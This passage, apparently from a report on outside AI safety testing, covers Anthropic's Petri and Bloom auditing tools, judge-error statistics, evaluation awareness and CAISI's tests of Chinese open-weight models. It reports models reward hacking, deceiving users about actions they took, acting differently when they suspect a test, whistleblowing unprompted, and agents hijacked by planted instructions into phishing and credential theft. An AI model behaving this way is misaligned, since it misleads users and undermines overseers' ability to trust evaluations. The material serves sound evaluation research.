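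A company that runs such a test learns where its competitors draw the line on sensitive subjects. This could help it make its own product safer, or show it how much it can allow without standing out. A Covalen document described the results as useful for "model comparison and compliance". Evidence that competitors have the same problem could also help a company facing regulators, and the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into AI and child safety in September 2025 that covers Meta, OpenAI and Google. Thousands of a competitor's replies could also serve as training data, whether or not Meta used them that way.

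Meta had reason to want such evidence. According to NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots*, an expert witness in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta cited internal tests in which the company's chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI testing organisation Humane Intelligence, told WIRED that safety can become "a convenient cover for anticompetitive practices" in projects like this one.

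None of this would change whether a chatbot gave dangerous advice to an account registered to a child. A rival's motives matter more for the totals, because the rival chooses the prompts, decides what counts as harmful and can withhold results that embarrass it. Campaign groups have motives too. The Center for Countering Digital Hate wants tighter regulation, but it published its prompts and counts, so readers can see how much the 53% depends on the prompts it chose.

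The best check on a rival's comparison is for someone else to ask every product, including the rival's own, the same questions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN did something close to this in an investigation published in March 2026, which tested ten chatbots through accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Eight of the ten helped plan violent attacks, and Meta AI was one of two that did so in almost every exchange, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*.

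## Petri: one AI system questioning another

Testing chatbots through invented accounts takes a lot of human labour. In October 2025 Anthropic released a free tool, Petri, that hands most of this work to other AI models. One model holds a long conversation with the model under test, and another grades the transcript. Anyone with API access to a model can test it with Petri without help from its developer.

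### How an audit works

An audit starts with a seed instruction, a short description in plain English of the situation the researcher wants to create. One built-in seed, for instance, sets up a conversation with a user in a manic episode to test whether the model will flatter them.

The auditor model turns this paragraph into a scene. It invents the user, writes a system prompt for the target (the model under test) and sends the opening message. If the scene needs tools, such as an inbox or company files, the auditor makes those up. When the target tries to open a file, the auditor writes the contents and sends them back. The target can therefore try to leak a document or email a regulator without anything leaving the conversation.

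If the target refuses, the auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else. An audit runs for up to 30 turns by default, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the tool's current documentation. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on 38 dimensions, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and whether the target did anything dangerous. The judge must cite particular messages to justify each score, which helps researchers find the transcripts worth reading themselves. Running all 170 or more built-in seeds takes a few hours.

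Petri normally reaches the target model through an API and supplies its own system prompt, so a Petri score for GPT-5 doesn't measure how ChatGPT behaves.

### The first results

For the launch, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. The seeds covered deception, sycophancy, encouragement of delusions, help with harmful requests, resistance to shutdown, power-seeking and reward hacking, which means meeting the literal terms of a task but not its intent. Each model received an overall score for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, about 0.15, and GPT-5 scored slightly higher. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-4o had the highest scores, about 0.42 to 0.44.

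Anthropic's model came first in the company's own test. Unlike Meta, Anthropic published its tool and seeds, so sceptics can rerun the comparison. The company also called the evaluation "very provisional" and noted that Sonnet 4.5 often speculated that it was being tested, which makes any ranking harder to interpret.

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) explains that the absolute scores depend on how many of the seeds could plausibly bring out each behaviour. That number is largely arbitrary, so a score of 0.15 doesn't mean that a model misbehaves 15% of the time. The 53% in *Fake Friend* had the same weakness.

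The launch study's work on whistleblowing is more informative than its ranking. In several audits, target models had tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. To find out why, the researchers placed models in fictional companies, gave them routine jobs such as summarising documents, and put evidence of wrongdoing in the files. They then changed one feature of the scenario at a time. Models reported less when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act, when the company's leaders weren't complicit, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. Some even tried to report companies for putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suggests that the models may be following familiar story patterns more than weighing harm. A team could have run the same experiment without Petri, but it would have had to build every version of the company by hand.

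### Later versions, and Bloom

Petri 2.0 came out in January 2026 with 70 more seeds. For its new comparison, Anthropic used one of its own models and one of OpenAI's as auditors, and three models as judges, one each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Each target went through 362 audits and received 1,086 sets of scores. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did about equally well, and better than the other models. Grok 4 stood out for deceiving users, often by doing something nobody had asked for and then misdescribing it when questioned. Using judges from several companies reduces the risk of a developer's judge skewing the results towards its own models, though Anthropic still chose the seeds.

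Later in 2026, Petri 3.0 separated the auditor and target into components that users can modify independently. Anthropic also handed the project to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluation tools, so that people would see the results as neutral.

Petri is good at discovering behaviours but poor at measuring how common they are, partly because an auditor that can rewind after a refusal gets several chances to elicit a behaviour. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) describe a companion tool in *Bloom* that measures how often a behaviour occurs. A researcher describes one behaviour, and Bloom's models analyse the description, invent many scenarios around it, play them out without rewinding, and score the transcripts. The main measure is the share of conversations that score at least 7 out of 10. Gupta and colleagues measured four behaviours in 16 models, with 100 conversations in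 each run. They also planted ten quirks on purpose to test whether Bloom could detect them, and it distinguished the altered model from the ordinary one for nine. The exception was self-promotion, which the ordinary model did just as much.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Even a good judge can badly distort the rate of a rare behaviour. Suppose that a model gives a bad reply 1% of the time, and that the judge catches 90% of bad replies but wrongly flags 2% of good ones. In 10,000 replies:

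- 100 are bad, and the judge flags 90 of them.
- 9,900 are good, and the judge flags 198 of them.

That makes 288 flags and a reported failure rate of 2.9%, almost three times the true rate. More than two-thirds of the flags are false alarms. A model that never failed would still have a reported failure rate of 2%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the general relationship. Write *θ* for the true failure rate, *s* for the share of bad replies that the judge catches, and *f* for the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. Then

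reported rate = *θs* + (1 − *θ*)*f*

For common behaviours, the measured rate is too low rather than too high. With the judge in the example, this happens when the true rate is above about 17%, because missed failures then outnumber false alarms. A true rate of 50% would be measured as 46%.

Turning the formula round recovers the true rate:

*θ* = (reported rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

In the example, that is (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or 1%. To estimate *s* and *f*, people label a sample of replies and compare their labels with the judge's. The sample has to be large when failures are rare. If the judge wrongly flagged four of 200 good replies, the best estimate of *f* is 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. Given the uncertainty in *f* alone, the true failure rate could be anything from zero to about 2.6%. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts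 for this uncertainty as well as the usual sampling error.

People could instead read all 288 flagged replies and throw out the false alarms. That leaves 90 real failures, or 0.9% of all replies, which is close to the true rate of 1%. But the 9,712 replies that the judge passed include ten more failures, and a reader would have to check about 2,500 of those replies for a 95% chance of finding even one.

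Comparisons between models are even more fragile, because a judge may grade one model's answers more accurately than another's. Estimating the judge's errors once and applying the same correction to every model can therefore give the wrong ranking. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tried a shared correction on biology questions and got a confident result that ranked the better model below the worse one. It is safer to have people label a separate sample of answers for each model. Human labels contain errors too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how these affect the corrected rate.

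Bloom's developers, Gupta and colleagues, labelled 40 transcripts by hand and compared their scores with those of 11 candidate judge models. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 would mean that both ranked the transcripts in the same order. Forty transcripts are enough to reject a poor judge but far too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 2%. Even if all 40 had shown good behaviour and the judge had flagged none, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 7%.

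### How the auditor's materials change the result

The auditor can distort a score as much as the judge can. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether extra material helps an auditor draw out bad behaviour from coding agents. Some auditors got nothing extra, while others got the code of a real open-source program for inspiration, or transcripts of the target taking a benchmark (a standard test) for a similar behaviour.

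The researchers used two auditors, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, and two targets, Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They tested for harmful compliance, sycophancy and reward hacking, and planned 20 audits for every combination. Three other models served as judges. Only reward hacking showed a consistent effect. The table gives the average reward hacking score on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more cheating.

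| Auditor | Target | Nothing extra | Codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Grok 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

Across all four pairs, the codebase cut the odds of a higher score to about a quarter (odds ratio 0.28, 95% interval 0.15 to 0.52). The transcripts multiplied the odds of a higher score by about 25 (95% interval 12 to 49). With GPT-5.6 Sol as auditor, scores were already so low that a codebase could lower them only a little.

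Auditors given the transcripts had also received the benchmark's abstract, a one-paragraph summary of how it works. When Slater and colleagues supplied the abstract alone, most of the increase remained, so the auditors had probably learned more from the abstract than from the transcripts. The increase disappeared when the researchers switched to another team's reward-hacking scenarios, but the reduction from a codebase still appeared in three of the four pairs.

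Slater and colleagues offer two explanations for that reduction. The codebase may tie the auditor to a setting poorly suited to bringing out cheating, so that the audit misses a real fault. Or the more realistic setting may lead the target to behave better, which would mean the higher scores without a codebase overstated the problem. Realism ratings rose in the two pairs where cheating fell most, which fits the second explanation, but the three judges barely agreed on those ratings.

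The first column may matter most to anyone reading a Petri score, because it shows that the score can change with the auditor. With nothing extra, Grok 4.5 averaged 1.7 when GPT-5.6 Sol questioned it and 4.8 when another copy of Grok did. A published score therefore needs to come with the names of the auditor and the judge, and preferably with results from more than one auditor.

### When a model recognises the test

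Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably in a test, which may change how it behaves. Some models write this suspicion in their reasoning, where researchers can count how often it appears. The count is a minimum, since a model can recognise a test without saying so.

Asking models directly gives something closer to a maximum for how well they can recognise tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) had 12 models sort 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model did best. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no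 evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

Developers can also look inside the model, which outsiders can't do with a commercial model. Anthropic's investigators looked for signs that Claude Mythos 5.2 treated an audit as a test and let that shape a real choice. They found strong signs in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the forum writer cheema (2026) takes these figures from Anthropic's report and objects that the report gives little idea of how the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

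Recognising a test doesn't always change what a model does. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 voiced suspicion that it was being tested much more often than earlier models, but that the effects on its behaviour were so far modest. A small outside experiment in November, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), found a much larger effect in a newer model. Adding one line to tell the model that its task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% of runs to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used one artificial task, chosen because it seemed likely to show a difference, so the size of the drop may not carry over to other tasks.

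OpenAI researchers found a gap in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in safety tests with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test measured moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may therefore fail a test even though it would act safely in real use.

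### Making the scenarios realistic

Petri 2.0 added a filter that checks each of the auditor's messages before the target sees it and requests a rewrite if the message looks implausible. Anthropic also rewrote the old seeds with more concrete detail. Together these changes cut evaluation awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%, counting only suspicion that the models wrote out. But the more natural scenes hid the temptation so well that some targets never noticed it, and those targets got good scores without having resisted anything.

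Audits are more realistic when the auditor has materials from real deployments. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) gave the auditor real system prompts, tool descriptions and codebases. They then showed a judge pairs of transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and counted how often it picked the audit as the real one. A judge that couldn't tell them apart would pick the audit half the time. In reward-hacking scenarios, the real materials raised the rate from 4.6% to 32.8%.

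Unlike Slater and colleagues, Kissane and colleagues found no significant change in how often the target cheated. The two teams used different targets, and Kissane and colleagues graded each transcript yes or no. When Slater and colleagues regraded some of their audits that way, the effect of a codebase was no longer statistically significant, so the grading may explain part of the disagreement.

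Some scenarios look like tests even when they use real materials. In a story about an AI that could prevent its own shutdown, using real materials left the win rate near zero against a mix of real conversations. Rewriting the story raised the rate to 15%, and adding the materials to the new version raised it to 19%. The judge in that study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also found real conversations suspicious when people made harmful requests in them. Complete realism may be impossible in tests for the most serious dangers, because these situations look suspicious even when they're real.

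*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes two newer ways to make audits more realistic. In the first, a second copy of the target criticises each message the auditor plans to send, and the auditor can revise it before sending. This raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5. The second, an add-on called Dish, runs the target inside real coding software, with that software's own system prompt and tools. Dish raised the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 in coding audits from 9% to 21%.

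With the revised messages, scores for concerning behaviour rose for three of the four targets and fell for GPT-5.5. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused when an ordinary audit made the harm explicit, but it often went along when the harm was part of routine work, sometimes after noting the problem in its reasoning. GPT-5.5's worst scores had come largely from drastic steps that nobody had requested, and the realistic scenes no longer provoked them. Greater realism therefore changes which kinds of misconduct an audit can find.

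### What a clean result is worth

A clean result is reassuring only if a model that would misbehave in real use would also misbehave in the test. Suppose that a model recognises a share *a* of audits and always behaves well in those, but otherwise acts as it would in real use. The upper limit of 3/*n* after *n* clean tries then becomes

3 / (*n*(1 − *a*))

If the model recognises 80% of 300 clean audits as tests, for example, the limit rises from 1% to 5%. If it recognises all of them, the audits set no limit, and running more doesn't help. This assumes the worst case, that the model behaves perfectly in every test it recognises, which is probably too pessimistic for many current models. But a tester with black-box access can't measure *a* directly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a leading model because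 its output so often included suspicions that it was being tested.

A bad result also needs careful interpretation, since a model may act recklessly because it has detected that the scenario is not real. This hardly matters for requests for dangerous information, because instructions for a weapon are just as usable if the model treated the request as a test.

### Why release it openly?

Anthropic argues that no single organisation can check all the ways AI systems might fail. "We want more people to audit models," its researchers wrote in Petri's launch report. Building a test by hand means creating fake documents, tools and scoring rules, but Petri cuts the hands-on work of testing a new idea to minutes. Because Petri is openly released, outsiders can also contribute seeds and check a developer's results. The UK's AI Security Institute has used it extensively in its own tests.

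Much like an attacker, Petri's auditor searches for a conversation that gets a model to misbehave, and it can try again after every refusal. Someone who wants harmful output could use it for the same search, at low cost and without much skill. Many of the behaviours that Petri looks for, such as flattery or unwanted whistleblowing, would be of little use to them. But Petri also looks for help with harmful requests, and in the Petri 2.0 comparison, older models fairly often gave answers that could have helped with making dangerous drugs or planning terrorist attacks.

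Companies have some defences against this. Meridian Labs warns users that providers may block accounts that send too many harmful requests, and the auditor model may refuse to take part. When GPT-5.6 Sol was the auditor, OpenAI's safeguards blocked so many of its audits for harmful compliance that Slater and colleagues had to drop it from the analysis. They accept that companies are right to limit access to models without safeguards, but expect this to become a growing problem for independent researchers. These limits do less to stop an attacker who runs an open-weight model as the auditor, because no provider can block that model. The target's provider can still block the attacker's account.

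A skilled attacker could probably build a similar search without Petri, so its release does little more than save them some time. The release is more useful to people who couldn't have built one, including small research groups and less capable attackers.

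## DeepSeek's models tested without DeepSeek

No provider can block a tester who downloads a model and runs it on their own machines. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published tests of three open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found them far easier to misuse than American models and more likely to repeat the Chinese government's claims. It has since tested newer Chinese models, with more mixed results.

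### The September 2025 evaluation

The three models were R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies. Ticong reports in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025) that CAISI ran downloaded copies of the DeepSeek models instead of using the company's API. Any filters or hidden instructions on DeepSeek's own service therefore did not affect the results.

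One set of tests measured agent hijacking, which is what CAISI calls attacks that plant malicious instructions in the emails, web pages and files an AI agent reads as it works. Agents built on R1-0528, which CAISI considered DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on leading US models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

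That ratio doesn't show how often the attacks worked. No rate can exceed 100%, so the US average can't have been above about 8%, but the DeepSeek and US rates could have been 96% and 8%, or 12% and 1%. A business would react very differently to those two pairs. Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives actual rates for a different DeepSeek model, V3.1. Agents built on it sent the phishing email in 48% of hijacking attempts, while agents built on the leading US model never did.

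CAISI also sent the models openly malicious requests, using a common bypass. R1-0528 responded to 94% of them, compared with 8% for the US models. However, CAISI used only one bypass for this comparison, and a bypass that works against one company's training may do little against another's. In 2026, CAISI made its tests fairer by trying 30 public bypasses on each model and using whichever worked best.

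In the last comparison, which was political, DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the US models. *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025), a non-government test by China Media Project, found that R1-0528 gave a satisfactory answer to only one of its sensitive questions, or 2%, and evaded most of the rest. This gives limited support to the first result, because a model could evade questions without repeating official claims, or repeat them without evading questions.

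The size of the political effect also depends on the language. In November 2025, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that the model's answers agreed with an average of about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English. The share was very low in Spanish and Arabic. A tester who used only English would have concluded that the model was fairly open. CAISI had expanded its set of questions since September, so these scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

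### The 2026 evaluations

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the most detailed of the later reports, covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June. CAISI considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, and about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. The model's safeguards did well on some tests and badly on others.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
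|---|---|
| 31 public hijacking attacks | None succeeded |
| Hijacking attacks tailored to the model by an automated search | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as closed US models |
| 30 openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most, with or without a bypass |
| 10 tasks that involved building a working software exploit | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more often than US models, but less often than other Chinese models |

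The hijacking test covered four malicious tasks, with the instructions hidden in an email, a calendar event or a document. For each model and each combination of task and hiding place, CAISI chose the most effective attack on one set of scenarios and measured its success on another. The second set matters because the best of 31 attacks on any one set will have succeeded partly by luck. The search for tailored attacks was narrower, with one malicious task, one hiding place and five runs. That may be why CAISI says only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open-weight models. Evaluation awareness could also have helped GLM-5.2 here.

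Even so, this result suggests that the 12-times figure shouldn't be applied to Chinese models in general. The figure is also out of date for DeepSeek. In June 2026 the think tank CNAS (2026) wrote that DeepSeek-based agents "are 12 times more likely" to follow malicious instructions, but the figure came from tests of R1-0528, and DeepSeek had released V4 by then. Its newer models could be better or worse.

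The two cyber results in the table are compatible because the requests were of different kinds. Each of the 30 refused requests stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. In the exploit tasks, the model was given a known flaw in the software that runs code inside the Chrome browser and asked to build the most powerful attack it could. Security researchers do this work too, so it is dual use, meaning it serves both protection and attack. An attacker can leave out the motive, so a high refusal rate on openly malicious requests is weak evidence that the model would refuse a competent attacker.

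CAISI also measured how much relevant detail each answer contained. Bypasses often reduced the detail in GLM-5.2's answers, so a test that counted only whether the model complied would have overstated how useful the bypasses were. The biology test scores compliance and detail but not accuracy, so a long, confident but wrong answer counts as a failure of the safeguards, even though it might hinder an attacker.

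In July, CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or attacking a simulated company network. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack and the best US models reached step 28.5, but the US models ran with their filters switched off, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, against a network with no active defenders. That result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

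Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, drew even more attention. Z.ai announced it in August and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In September, CAISI judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues then tested its safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), they reported that simple techniques got past the safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, and that the same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic sells Claude, so it has an interest in that comparison. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation in October that put GLM-5.3's ability to write attack code at more than twice its predecessor's, according to the Japanese news report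 *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

CAISI (2026) published results on the capability and cost of DeepSeek's V4 Pro but none on its safeguards. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine of the research group FAR.AI found in *Security Stress Test* (2026) that V4 Pro refused every harmful request they made directly. They also found that attackers with little skill could get past its safeguards almost every time.

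### A government testing a rival's products

CAISI is part of the US government, which competes with China over AI. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the September report as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". In his AI Action Plan, President Trump had told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models and publish the results. The tasks of the centre, since renamed CAISSI, include ensuring "U.S. dominance" of international standards, according to NIST.

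The political stakes have since risen. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared Chinese models to the Huawei network equipment that American carriers bought because it was cheap and that the country later paid billions to remove. Evidence that the models are unsafe would help the case for restricting them. CAISI chooses the tests and decides what to publish, as Meta did when it tested its competitors' chatbots.

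CAISI's published methods answer part of this objection. CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks for V4 Pro before it saw any results, so it couldn't drop the ones on which DeepSeek did well. A hostile tester could make a model look bad by running it with poor settings. To rule this out, CAISI used the developers' recommended settings and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. It also reproduced two of Z.ai's scores and used Z.ai's preferred prompt on the mathematics tests, where results were 5–10% lower without it.

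CAISI has also published results that don't serve the US government's interests. In September 2025 it reported that one US model cost 35% less to use than the best DeepSeek model at a similar level of performance. But in May 2026 it reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than the most cost-competitive US model on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI also reported favourably on GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking.

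On capability, other testers mostly agree with CAISI. UK AISI's separate tests also placed GLM-5.2 close to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the best US models, while DeepSeek estimated three to six months in its own paper, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes. Each estimate favours the side that made it, but they differ by only a few months.

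The safeguard results are harder to check. Anyone with enough computing power can download GLM-5.2 and repeat the public capability tests, but CAISI keeps its hijacking, cyber-safeguard and biology questions private. It has good reasons to, since developers could train their models on published questions, and some of the questions could themselves be dangerous. Outsiders therefore have to take the most politically useful numbers largely on trust.

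The comparison is also uneven by design. In the GLM-5.2 report, CAISI tested the closed US models through their companies' services, with the usual filters on, and ran the Chinese models without filters. CAISI explains that a business running GLM-5.2 on its own servers would get the model in that form, and warns that tests through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's API could give different results. This is the right comparison for a business choosing between a downloaded Chinese model and a hosted American one. But readers can't tell from it which company trained its model more carefully, because the filters also affect the American scores.

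Comparing American and Chinese open-weight models, all without filters, would separate differences between the models from the effects of filters. CAISI had a suitable American model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in September 2025, but the summary of its report from that month gives one combined figure of 8% for the US reference models.

So the objection weakens CAISI's exact ratios more than its finding that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak. That finding is probably right, since FAR.AI, which isn't part of any government, reached a similar conclusion about a later model. No method can correct for the choice of subject, though. CAISI is instructed to look for malign influence and security flaws in foreign models, and its reports include American models mainly as the standard of comparison.

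### Listing everything a model avoids

The political results are especially open to this objection, because the tester has to decide which questions are sensitive and which answers are misleading. By July 2025 the State and Commerce Departments were using a standard set of questions to score Chinese models against Beijing's positions, according to Pakistan Today's *U.S. agencies evaluate censorship in Chinese language models* (2025). It isn't clear whether CAISI's questions came from that project.

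Researchers have tried to rely less on their own judgment when choosing questions. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (2025) took Chinese-language news articles, removed the names, dates and places, and turned them into open-ended questions in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. This method bases the questions on news coverage, though someone still has to choose which news to use.

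In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) try to identify every topic that a model refuses to discuss, without starting from a set of questions. They call this task refusal discovery. Broadly, an automated crawler gets the model to reveal topics it avoids, then uses those topics to find more. This can turn up topics that no tester would have thought to ask about.

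To measure how complete such a search is, researchers need a model whose forbidden topics they already know. Rager and colleagues used Tulu-3-8B, an open model whose safety training data is public, and drew up a list of 36 topics. Recall is the share of a known list that a search finds:

recall = known topics found / all known topics

The crawler found 31 of the 36 topics within a limit of 1,000 prompts, a recall of 86%. It used about 32 prompts for each topic found. A longer search might have found some of the missing five. A crawler that named every possible topic would score 100%, because recall doesn't count false alarms.

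With a commercial model, nobody outside the company has the full list, so recall can't be calculated. Running the search twice gives a rough substitute. If two independent searches find *m* and *n* topics, and *k* topics appear in both, the estimated total is

*m* × *n* / *k*

Suppose the searches find 40 and 45 topics, with 30 in common. The estimated total is then 60 topics, of which the two searches together have found 55. The true total is probably higher, because both searches will tend to find the same easy topics and miss the same obscure ones.

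Rager and colleagues also ran their crawler on Anthropic's closed Claude Haiku and on three larger open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1-70B. That model is a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek trained to reason, not the full R1 that CAISI tested. The crawler found that its pattern of refusals looked like deliberate censorship. On some political topics the model skipped its usual reasoning and gave an answer in line with the Party's position, which suggested that it had memorised the answer.

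Another of the three was R1-1776, which the search company Perplexity had retrained and promoted as free of Chinese censorship. The full version matched that claim fairly well, but the researchers found that some of the Party-aligned refusals returned in a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely to save memory. Many people use quantised copies because these run on cheaper hardware. Someone who had read a good test of the full model could therefore download a quantised copy and get refusals that the test had ruled out.

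A list of refusals misses part of what CAISI was looking for. A model that answers every question with the official line would appear entirely open on such a list because it refuses nothing, so someone also has to read the answers.

### What open weights change

Outside testers don't need an account to use an open-weight model, so nobody can suspend them or move them to stricter settings halfway through. They can also inspect and alter the weights, although CAISI's safeguard tests relied on prompts.

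A downloaded model also can't change without notice, whereas ChatGPT may have done so between the Youth AI Safety Institute's two rounds of testing. With a saved copy of the weights, a researcher can run the same test a year later. If the software, settings and random seed (the number that fixes the model's random choices) are also the same, the replies should match almost exactly. The largest models need expensive data-centre hardware. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with some of Nvidia's most powerful chips, and used a quantised version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own users.

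Google could answer GAO by pointing to improvements in its models. DeepSeek can also release a better model, but it can't fix or recall the copies people already have. Struppek and colleagues point out that a bypass for such a model can keep working indefinitely, which also makes it harder to decide who should be told about it.

People who download an open-weight model can remove its safety controls and run it without any provider, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) explains. CAISI therefore treats its results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model. A refusal rate measured with prompts is some evidence about casual misuse, but very little about misuse by a skilled attacker who has the weights. The model's abilities matter more for that attacker, so a measurement such as Kimi K3's 17 steps out of 32 is a more useful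 warning.

In hijacking, by contrast, the victim is the person running the agent. A company whose agent reads customers' emails has strong reason to keep the model's defences in place, and an outside attacker can't remove them. Of CAISI's safeguard results, resistance to hijacking therefore carries over best from its servers to real use, provided the company runs the same version of the model.

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company instead of running the models themselves. The host may add filters that block requests the bare model would answer, or it may serve a modified copy with fewer safeguards. It may also quantise the model to save money, which in R1-1776's case brought back some of the refusals. CAISI's figures describe the files it downloaded, so a customer of a hosting company would have to test that company's service, and may not be able to tell which version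 of the model the company is running.

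## Checking which model is answering

A customer who can't look inside a hosted service can often still find out whether it runs the model it advertises, and whether it has changed since an earlier date, by sampling its replies and comparing them statistically. Safety testers need to know both, because an unannounced change can make their results outdated.

### Why a safety result expires

Providers rewrite hidden instructions, upgrade the software that runs their models, and retrain the models to block new bypasses. They may also quantise a model, or swap in a smaller one, to save money. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) add in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that when the advertised model is overloaded, a provider may send some requests to another model with spare capacity.

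Some changes surprise the provider too. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the version of Grok on X ran with altered hidden instructions three times in 2025, with two cases blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update. Bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure also made Claude's replies worse for weeks that year before anyone detected them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

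Testers can miss a change of model even when it is announced. In January 2026 the hosting company Together AI recorded in its public changelog that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model would now go to a different one with 14 billion. A program that kept asking for the old name would have received replies from the new model. A name can also cover several versions from the start. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) point out in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* that the on-device model Apple lets outside developers use is not the specialised version that Apple benchmarks.

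### How ChatGPT changed in 2023

An early study showed how much a model's behaviour can change between updates. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI offered at the same time through its API. The researchers asked 100 sensitive questions that the models weren't supposed to answer directly, and labelled every reply by hand.

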